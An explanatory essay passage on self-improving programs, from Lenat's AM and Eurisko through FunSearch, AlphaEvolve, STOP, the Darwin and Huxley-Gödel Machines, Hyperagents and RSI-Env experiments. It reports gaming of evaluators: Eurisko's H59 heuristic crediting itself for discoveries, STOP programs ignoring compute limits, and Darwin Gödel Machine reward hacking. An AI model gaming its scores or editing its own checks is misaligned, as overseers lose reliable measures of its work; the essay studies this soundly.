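HADA had a numerical score for every optimiser it wrote. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that had no such score. AM explored elementary mathematics by writing short pieces of Lisp code that each defined a concept. Lenat (1979) explains in *AM article for AI Handbook* that no single discovery was its goal and no behaviour counted as right or wrong. AM relied instead on about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what might be interesting.

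### How AM chose what to explore

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, lists and operations on them. Each concept had a Worth between 0 and 1,000 and slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. All AM did was fill in slots, which sometimes meant creating new concepts.

AM kept an agenda of tasks it could do next, such as finding examples of prime numbers. Each heuristic that proposed a task had to attach a reason, and AM combined the ratings of a task's reasons into a priority. It then carried out the highest-priority task, which usually led to new tasks, and repeated the process.

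For example, AM tested random pairs of sets for equality and found that very few were equal. One of its heuristics was that if a test fails ten times as often as it succeeds, a weaker version might be more interesting. AM weakened equality in several ways, one of which amounted to "has the same length as". It then used another heuristic to look for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length identical. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so all lists of three items became (T T T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

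AM then defined addition, multiplication and the divisors of a number. Following a heuristic about extreme cases, it looked at numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one, so it lowered the Worth of both concepts. It found plenty with exactly two, the primes, and raised the Worth of that concept. It also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It treated addition the way it had treated multiplication and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

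AM therefore had a selection signal, even though it had no target. In *Results* (1976), a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Lenat tested how much this signal mattered.

| Change to AM | Effect on major discoveries |
|---|---|
| Every concept starts with a Worth of 200 | About 3 times slower |
| Every Worth stays at 200 throughout | About 5 times slower, with the delay growing |
| AM picks at random from the top 20 tasks | About 3 times slower |
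| AM keeps every task ever proposed and picks at random, with starting Worths of 200 | At least 100 times slower |

The starting Worth values made little difference to what AM found, because it corrected them as it went. It lowered the Worth of overrated concepts when they led nowhere, and it eventually explored the underrated ones. But when AM picked at random from everything on the agenda, useless concepts multiplied and overwhelmed the search. Lenat warned that AM was too improvised for the exact figures to mean much.

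Lenat also judged AM's discoveries himself, counting one as major if he recognised it as good mathematics. In what he called perhaps AM's best run, it carried out about 200 tasks and ended with 300 concepts. He estimated that 25 of the new concepts were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were a waste of effort. During the run, he also gave AM efficient methods for finding square roots, factors and divisors, because its own were too slow.

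AM depended heavily on its initial concepts too. When Lenat removed equality, AM never rediscovered it and never reached numbers. Instead, it derived boring results about different kinds of lists and sets.

### Why it ran dry

Lenat's first explanation was that AM could invent concepts but not heuristics. Its heuristics were about sets and general operations, and they became less useful as AM moved further into number theory.

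A few years later, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* put more weight on how AM represented its concepts. *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by Lenat, gives the example of AM's two-line Lisp definition of a set of sets. Replacing "Set" with "List" produced another meaningful concept. Many mathematical ideas have short definitions in Lisp, so a small edit to one definition often produces the definition of another idea. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, their definitions grew to half a page, and an edit to code that long seldom produces anything useful.

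Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, identified a more specific fault in the heuristic that turned lists into numbers. The heuristic worked only once, because it could recognise only a few kinds of change to a list's structure, and the rows of Ts it produced had no structure left for it to use. A more general version might have gone on to derive fractions from pairs of numbers. Haase concluded that a discovery program must be able to use its own discoveries to make new ones. Any system meant to improve itself repeatedly must likewise be able to build on its own improvements, and a high score on the first round would not show whether it can.

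Others doubted that anyone knew why AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three successive explanations from Lenat and his co-authors, the latest of which was that AM lacked common knowledge about the world, and objected that no one had rigorously tested any of them. He suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts produced so many interesting ones that heuristics were hardly necessary. As evidence, he cited a program by a student, Weimin Shen, that applied a set of operators by brute force and found addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms.

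Shen used different operators from AM's, so his result doesn't contradict the hundredfold slowdown in Lenat's last experiment. It does suggest that well-chosen operators can largely replace a sense of what is interesting. Someone still has to choose the operators, and Shen knew which mathematics he hoped to find.

### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its heuristics. Each heuristic was a concept with its own Worth and a record of its performance, so heuristics could inspect and edit one another. At first, the results were terrible. A heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, often long blocks of Lisp, and edits to them had the same problem as edits to AM's longer definitions. Lenat split these parts into many small slots, such as one for a quick test of relevance and another for printing results. The average piece of code shrank from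 60 lines to 3, and many more edits produced useful heuristics.

In one case, Eurisko changed an AND to an OR in a heuristic's quick test of relevance. The new version passed the test more often but wasn't actually relevant any more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each new heuristic a limited chance to apply, tracked the results, and permanently kept the AND/OR rule and a variant of another. This is a small example of recursive self-improvement, because a failed edit led to a rule about how to make edits.

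Eurisko also produced one of the earliest recorded cases of reward hacking. A new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could edit any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat had to put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it.

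Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. It was machine-made itself, and happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Lenat had also hoped Eurisko would improve the code that controlled its main loop, but its changes to that code always caused bugs.

Eurisko had its most famous success in a domain with an outside test, the wargame Traveller. Players spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, subject to more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between different fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design heuristics. When the results formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it kept the competing heuristics but lowered their Worth. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different design.

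Eurisko's fleets exploited gaps in the rules. A hit to a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so the program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat had set out to win the tournament, so he counted exploiting these loopholes as success. If he had wanted designs for a real navy, it would have been reward hacking.

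Lenat's own judgment was a selection signal alongside the battles. Each morning, he looked through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

In mathematics, Eurisko relied on its own ratings of what was interesting, which Lenat then checked. In about 500 hours, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful one for set theory or number theory. Lenat thought this might be because people had already explored the subject thoroughly. He compared domains only informally, but in the two he considered most successful, Traveller and three-dimensional chip design, the program could check its designs by simulating them.

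Dietterich's complaint about untested explanations also applies to Eurisko. Follow-up experiments are now possible because seveno4 has published the program's long-lost source code, with instructions for running it, in *EURISKO*.

### Searching with an exact evaluator

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), also search by editing programs. They use a language model to make the edits instead of AM's fixed operators, and an evaluator instead of Worth. The evaluator is a program that runs each candidate and scores it. Both systems repeat four steps.

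1. The system samples a few programs from an archive, favouring those with high scores.
2. It shows them to a language model, which writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and rejects it if it crashes or takes too long.
4. The system stores the program and its score, so that it can serve as a parent later.

One problem given to FunSearch was to find a large cap set, a collection of points on a grid with no three in a line. People wrote the code that builds the set, and the language model rewrote only a short function that set the order in which points were tried. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. The evaluator only had to count the points and check for lines, so the score was exact. AlphaEvolve can edit much longer programs, and it keeps them varied with an archive based partly on MAP-Elites.

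*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, gives a formula for one step of such a search. In simplified notation it reads

$$\text{program} \sim g_{\theta}(\text{task}, \text{edit}, \text{context}), \qquad \text{score} = R\big(\mathcal{E}(\text{program})\big)$$

The language model g, with weights θ, writes a program based on the task, the kind of edit to make (a first draft, an improvement, a bug fix or a combination of two programs) and the context, which includes any parent programs and their results. The sandbox ℰ runs the program, and the evaluator R scores the outcome. This system separately chooses parents based on their novelty and recent progress as well as their scores.

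FunSearch improves programs while the model's parameters θ stay the same. Frontis-MA1 also trains the model on edits that scored well, so the model gets better at improving programs. The researchers tested the original and trained models on a set of machine-learning competitions, using the same search method and 12 hours per task. The average medal rate was 39.39% for the original model and 60.61% for the trained one. On a separate benchmark of scientific problems, the trained model matched the best known result on 70% of tasks, up from 50%.

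This is close to a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget. But both models were solving problems they were given, not building their own successors. The researchers also filtered the 5,758 training tasks for quality, so the evaluator's exact scores depended on an earlier judgement about which tasks were worth scoring.

### AlphaEvolve's small closed loop

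AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving its own successor because Google used it on the systems that train Gemini, the family of language models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. It made one low-level routine for multiplying matrices 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up a routine for FlashAttention, a method used in many language models, by as much as 32.5%. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

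These tasks suit the method because a computer can measure running time and check that the faster code still gives the right answers. The loop exists, but its effect is small. Making the kernel 23% faster cut its running time by about 19% but total training time by only 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of training. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved little more than 5%. If AlphaEvolve found another 1% saving for every generation of Gemini, halving the training time would take 69 generations, and each saving would have to come from a new source.

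AlphaEvolve's mathematical records from 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. The best known was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Applied repeatedly to large n-by-n matrices, it needs roughly n^2.79 multiplications. Theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, but these were impractical. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month. The proof concerns very large matrices, so it doesn't determine the fewest multiplications for the 4-by-4 case.

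### When the test is smaller than the job

An evaluator can be exact and still measure the wrong thing. A search for better learning algorithms has to use small tasks as a proxy, because training a large neural network to test every candidate would take too much compute.

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, started with empty programs and basic mathematical operations. It scored each program by how well it learned simple image-classification tasks. The search rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with several refinements that researchers use. No one had told it to look for these refinements, and the ones it found were useful under the conditions of the test. When there were few training examples, it found ways to add noise, which discourages memorisation. When training was short, it found a step size that shrinks over time.

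The 2023 search that produced the Lion optimiser began with AdamW and tested its variants on small models. After some simplification by people, the result was

$$\text{update} = \text{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g\big)$$

Here g is the current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, and β₁ sets the balance between them. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every weight moves by the same amount. If the combined values for two weights are 0.02 and −3, Lion changes both by the same amount in opposite directions. It also stores one running average for each weight, while AdamW stores two.

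Lion transferred well to many larger models, but the researchers did not select it using small tasks alone. As the search continued, scores on the small tasks kept rising while performance on larger ones began to fall, so the researchers tested promising candidates on progressively larger tasks and kept those that still did well. Because these larger tasks helped determine which candidates were kept, only later trials on other models could provide an independent check. Lion had little or no advantage in some of those trials, such as those with small training batches.

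The shape of the curve therefore depends on which score it plots. Gains usually become rarer even on the score that guides the search. If candidates were independent random attempts, new records would become rarer as they did in the loop of 99 worthless changes. Doubling the number of evaluations would add about 0.7 records on average, whether from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. A search that builds on its best programs can set records more often than this, but only while it can still find useful edits. HADA made most of its progress in two of its 100 steps, and AM's performance was already declining near the end of a run of about 200 tasks.

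### What a proof checker leaves open

In mathematics, an evaluator can check the real task instead of a smaller substitute. A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof written in a formal language and verifies that every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. Zhou's language models learned to write wrong answers that other models accepted, but a persuasive style doesn't help an invalid proof pass Lean's check. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

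Automatic proof checking helps explain why AI moved so fast in mathematics in 2026. A system can attempt a proof thousands of times without a person reading the failures, and successful proofs can serve as training data. Checking also lets other people accept a long proof without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, for example, came with a Lean formalisation of the exponent. But proof checkers are decades old, so they cannot explain the timing without the improvement in the models.

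A proof checker would not have certified one false claim that AM accepted. In AM's examples, whenever numbers multiplied to give a perfect square, the numbers themselves seemed to be squares. AM accepted this as a general rule and merged two different concepts, although 2 × 8 = 16 and neither 2 nor 8 is a square. However, a proof checker would accept a proof that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged as readily as a proof of unique factorisation, and it has nothing like Worth to rank one above the other.

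The survey by Chen and colleagues similarly distinguishes verifying a result from choosing what is worth evaluating. Their ranking of signals, with formal verifiers at the top, covers only verification. AI companies have often chosen what to evaluate by taking problems that mathematicians had already made famous.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to this in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the push to use famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics. Other mathematicians had raised related concerns that June in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who supports the declaration,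 said that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics" (Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

The argument applies Goodhart's law. For most of history, people who solved a famous problem usually had to develop ideas that others could use, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable sign of progress in understanding. A machine can increase that number by producing a proof that nobody learns anything from.

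One reply is that understanding can come later. Mathematicians can study a correct proof, simplify it and look for the idea that makes it work, and outside researchers have already re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices. But this supports the medallists' distinction as much as it answers their objection, because the researchers had to do further work that wasn't needed to verify the proof. A reward given only for verified proofs would not favour the version that people can follow.

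## What do agents that rewrite their own code select for?

Eurisko could rewrite its heuristics, but its changes to its main loop always caused bugs. Language models edit code well enough that some of these changes help, and several research groups have used them to build agents that rewrite themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one line of these agents as inspired by the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is worth making.

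In most of these systems, the language model's weights stay fixed and only the harness changes. The harness is ordinary code, so the model can read and rewrite it, including the parts that set how many attempts the model gets and which attempt counts as its answer. Suppose a model repairs a bug in 30% of its attempts. If a new harness runs three attempts and selects a working one whenever there is one, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, provided the attempts are independent. The agent solves more problems, although the model itself is no better and each repair takes more compute.

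### An improver that works on its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program that improves other programs. This improver takes a solution to a task, prompts a language model for better versions, scores each with the task's utility function u, and returns the highest-scoring one. Because the improver is itself a program, it can take its own code as the solution to improve.

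To do this, it needs a score for improvers. STOP uses the average score of the solutions that an improver I produces across a set of tasks D:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here s is the initial solution to a task and L is the language model. In each round, the current improver rewrites itself to raise this score:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

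The score measures how well an improver rewrites solutions to tasks, not how well it rewrites improvers. Zelikman and colleagues expected an improver that is good at one to be good at the other, though they note that an improver can get better at the tasks without getting better at improving itself.

The main task was to work out a hidden rule from examples, some of them mislabelled. Each example was a string of ten bits, and its label depended on whether an unknown subset of the bits contained an odd number of 1s. Over successive rounds of self-improvement, the average score on new instances rose with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%. The original improver had scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, so the starting score was a poor guide to which model would improve.

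GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies that did little harm to the task solutions but damaged the improver. One strategy replaced text at random, with a small chance of changing each line. Short solutions often still worked afterward, but the improver's code was longer and more likely to break.

Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of GPT-4's better improvers, unchanged, on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a type of logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about where to place facilities. GPT-4 had evidently found methods that worked beyond the original task, such as keeping several good solutions and varying how widely to search.

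Some unwanted changes also raised the score. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on computation, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver kept them. In another case, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so one bad rewrite can spoil every later round. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with a single coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them completely. The system then repeated four steps:

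1. It chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's failures on a coding benchmark and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child can therefore enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The score matters mainly when the system chooses the next parent. If agent i solves a share αᵢ of its tasks and has nᵢ children that can edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

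$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% but has no children gets a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of being chosen.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the system as using benchmarks in place of the proof that the Gödel machine required. A proof would cover all the later consequences of a change, whereas a benchmark measures only how well the new agent solves a sample of tasks. To link benchmark scores to later self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues assume that higher-scoring agents are also better at editing themselves, since editing an agent is a coding task.

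After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. The final agent's lower score on the full set suggests that selection partly favoured luck or a fit to those particular tasks.

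The agents had learned to edit specific lines instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped other models, though unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. With the same model on Polyglot, the final agent scored only slightly higher than the starting agent, 36.8% to 35.6%.

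They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points. A version in which the starting agent made every modification gained 19, so those points did not require a better improver. Letting modified agents make the modifications added the other 11 and raised the share of new agents that could edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. This is evidence of recursive self-improvement, although the table gives only one result for each reduced version. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so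 chance alone probably doesn't explain a ten-point difference.

The archive mattered even more. Without it, the system had to build on its latest working agent, however poor, and made almost no progress. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, so a rule that accepted only higher scores would have discarded them. The Darwin Gödel Machine has also engaged in reward hacking.

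### Judging agents by their descendants

An agent's own score can be misleading because it comes from a limited number of tasks and is therefore partly luck. It also measures how well the agent solves problems, which may differ from how well it improves agents. Making five attempts at every bug will raise the score without making the agent any better at redesigning itself. A tool that keeps a clear record of past failures may help the agent redesign itself without raising its score.

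Wang, Piękos and colleagues (*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, 2026) tested how well an agent's score predicts the success of its descendants. After each search, they compared each agent's rating, which was used to choose parents, with the best score any of its descendants reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. High-scoring agents tended to have better descendants, but there were many exceptions.

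The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by the pooled test results of its clade, C(a), which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a'\in C(a)} n_{\text{success}}(a')}{\sum_{a'\in C(a)} \big(n_{\text{success}}(a') + n_{\text{failure}}(a')\big)}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Here is an invented example with two parents, each with two children.

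| Tasks solved | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| First child | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Second child | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Pooled result | 27 of 60 (45%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

Suppose two parent agents, A and B, have two children each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A, because A solves more tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's changes led to better agents.

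The system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on the successes and failures in its clade, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. An agent whose clade has few results has a wide distribution, so the system sometimes chooses it over an agent with a higher pooled result.

A pooled average could undervalue a parent that has one excellent child and many poor ones. The system reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well, which increases their weight in the pool. It can do so because it tests agents on one task at a time, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on a batch of tasks. But pooling can't identify a promising agent before it has descendants, because until then its rating depends only on its own results.

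The pooled ratings had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with the best descendant's score, even after Wang and colleagues excluded the test results most directly connected to that descendant. Both systems started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each had 800 individual tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 34 tasks (56.7%) and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used much less computation, 517 processor-hours against 1,231, but some of that saving came from running jobs in parallel without making them wait for one another.

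In a longer search with 8,000 tests, the success rate on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then ran the final agent on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. This check confirmed an improvement, but of 5.3 points rather than 8.2.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assume that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent's benchmark performance matters. Judging agents by their descendants takes more account of long-term effects, but the descendants are still judged by the benchmark.

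### Hyperagents and the editable improver

The assumption that better performers are better at editing their own code is weaker outside coding. Learning to write better poetry doesn't teach an agent to write better code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a human-written prompt that told a model how to turn failures into proposed improvements. The agents could not change that prompt.

Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised November 2026). A hyperagent is a single program containing a part that solves tasks and an improver that can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The improver started with only the instruction to modify any part of the code. The system kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and used a similar rule for choosing parents.

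The experiments covered four domains. In coding, the success rate on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. In paper review, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search used a walking task, but in the final test agents had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The fourth domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, was reserved for later tests of transfer.

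These are the median test scores over five runs in paper review and robotics:

| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, starting improver makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt rewritten by people for these domains | 0.590 | 0.348 |

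Hyperagents did significantly better than every version except the one whose prompt people had adapted to each domain. An editable improver could therefore replace that manual work, but the experiment does not show that it is better than an adapted prompt.

The zeros for paper review are misleading. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because the underlying model could not judge papers. One later agent scored 49% while accepting 99% of papers, so an agent could get most of the way from 0.0 to 0.710 by fixing the format and accepting nearly everything. The versions with a median of 0.0 probably failed to fix the format in most of their runs.

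Some improvers did develop more general methods. They kept records of earlier scores and notes on what had gone wrong. In one run, accuracy fell to 52% after a change made the reviewer accept 94% of papers. In its notes, the improver attributed the drop to the more lenient instructions, and the next version added explicit grounds for rejection.

### Moving an improver to a new subject

To test whether these methods were useful elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from paper review and robotics to mathematics grading. They chose one from each run by how much its descendants had improved on it, giving less credit for improvements that took more generations. A gain of 0.10 counted as 0.06 in a child and 0.036 in a grandchild. This is another way of rating agents by their descendants, but they used it to choose which improver to test, not to guide the search.

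During the test, the improver could change the grader but not itself. The researchers measured how much better the best grader it produced in 50 steps was than the one it started with. This let them compare an early improver with a later one over the same number of steps, as in a swap test.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.00–0.13 |
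| Task-solving part only | 0.100 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54–0.63 |

Every run with a transferred improver gained at least 0.54, while the best run with nothing transferred gained 0.13. Of the five runs with only the task-solving part transferred, one gained 0.56 and the others gained 0.19 or less. Transferring the improver alone gave almost the full median gain, so little of the benefit came from a better starting grader. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine with customised prompts gained nothing in the same test. Among the experiments with self-rewriting agents described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that a system got better at improving.

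However, the starting grader also scored zero because of its output format. The transferred improvers came from runs in which the paper reviewer had the same problem, so they may have been better prepared to fix it. The gain of 0.630 therefore combines learning to give a readable grade with learning to grade well. The 50 steps also did not necessarily use equal compute, because a modified agent could call the language model more often within each step.

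Another experiment avoided the format problem by starting with ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people. After 200 steps with a transferred improver, accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The grader already worked, so this is a real improvement, but it is much smaller than the main result, and there was no matching run with the original improver.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improvements accumulate from one domain to the next by letting hyperagents continue to edit their improvers for 200 steps of mathematics grading. Those transferred from the earlier domains reached a median score of 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience clearly helped the transferred hyperagents progress faster at first, but it may not have raised the level they could eventually reach,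 since the others had nearly caught up by the end.

### What the agents could not change

Hyperagents can rewrite their prompts, tools, memory and improver. They cannot change the underlying model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations, and in the main experiments they could not change how the system chose parents. Keeping the evaluator out of reach prevents an agent from raising its score by making the test easier. (The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a related system, does allow its evaluation to change.)

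In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. In every run, the agents invented rules that balanced choosing high scorers with choosing agents that had rarely been chosen. The average test score across paper review and robotics was 0.491 with these rules, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

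The run with random parents comes closest to removing the target, since a high score did not give an agent more children. The average still rose from 0.030 to 0.428. But the improver could read the benchmark results when deciding what to change, and the researchers used benchmark scores to pick the best agent at the end. An archive lets a search follow many paths, including some that begin with a worse agent, but in all of these systems a fixed benchmark determines which path counts as a success.

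## What happens when the target is withheld or allowed to change?

Several 2026 experiments went further than choosing parents at random. Some hid the benchmark from the system, and others let the system replace its evaluator partway through a run.

### Told only to improve

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, ran perhaps the most direct test of a withheld target. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, a minimal harness with one tool for running commands and another for summarising its history. The system could rewrite the harness, train the model on data it had made, or both. Each new version then produced the next one, for up to ten three-hour rounds.

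A separate controller accepted any new version that was valid and ran, without checking whether it was better. Qu and colleagues measured whether versions improved on four benchmarks that the controller did not use.

They tried three kinds of goal. The open goal was to improve the system's capabilities without losing existing ones, in whatever direction the system chose. A broad goal named an area: reasoning, knowledge or the use of tools. The most specific goal named a benchmark and let the system request its score. This is how the system changed under the open goal:

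| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 65.2% | 73.2% | +8.0 |
| AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems) | 53.3% | 56.7% | +3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | 12.4% | 9.0% | −3.4 |
| SimpleQA (500 short factual questions) | 82.0% | 77.2% | −4.8 |

If the benchmarks are weighted equally, the average score rises by about 0.8 points. If SimpleQA counts for 40% and the others for 20% each, the average falls by 0.3. If every question counts equally, it falls by 1.2, because SimpleQA supplies 500 of the 817 questions. Whether the overall change is a gain or a loss therefore depends on the weights, and the open goal doesn't specify them. The hypothetical system that got better at mathematics and worse at recall had the same problem.

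Some of these changes are also tiny. The gain on AIME is one more problem out of 30, and the loss on Terminal-Bench is three tasks. Qu and colleagues report a single result for each configuration, so a second run might have given quite different results.

The run also involved less recursion than its budget would lead one to expect. In almost 29 hours, the controller accepted one new harness, produced by the original system, and no changes to the model's weights. The successor system spent the remaining time testing itself and analysing failures, and did not produce another version.

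Qu and colleagues repeated the experiment using stronger outside models to improve the system. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the controller accepted ten new harnesses in little more than an hour. The final system scored lower on all four benchmarks, with a 16.6-point drop on AIME, so it was worse however the benchmarks were weighted. GPT-6 Astra produced a mixed result like the system's own, with gains on GPQA and AIME and losses on the other two.

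### When naming the benchmark made things worse

A more specific goal might be expected to help, and on two of three benchmarks it did. These are the scores when the system improved itself:

| Benchmark | Before | Open goal | Matching broad goal | Named benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4% | 9.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| SimpleQA | 82.0% | 77.2% | 88.0% | 65.6% |

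On SimpleQA, the system that knew the benchmark and could ask for its score finished 16.4 points below where it started. This was possible because the controller still accepted any version that ran, even one that scored lower, and a stated objective guides selection only if it is used to decide which versions to keep.

The broad goals had odd side effects. AIME scores rose by 16.7 points under the tool-use goal and 13.4 under the knowledge goal, but did not change under the reasoning goal. The knowledge goal lowered GPQA scores by 12.2 points, or about 24 questions. On the equal-weight average, the open goal (+0.8) did worse than the tool-use goal (+5.5) but slightly better than the knowledge (+0.1) and reasoning (−0.9) goals.

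The knowledge run does show one improvement following another. A new harness raised the SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which brought the score to 88%. The original system was never tested on the same task, so it is unknown whether the new harness made the system better at writing those examples.

The open-goal system still had a measure of improvement, but Qu and colleagues left the system to choose it. The prompt instructed the system to build its own tests, run controlled comparisons and claim only improvements it had measured. Its decision to submit a version became the selection signal. Stroganov's models similarly decided whether to commit a new prompt, but they had far less opportunity to test it.

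### Trial runs in place of a score

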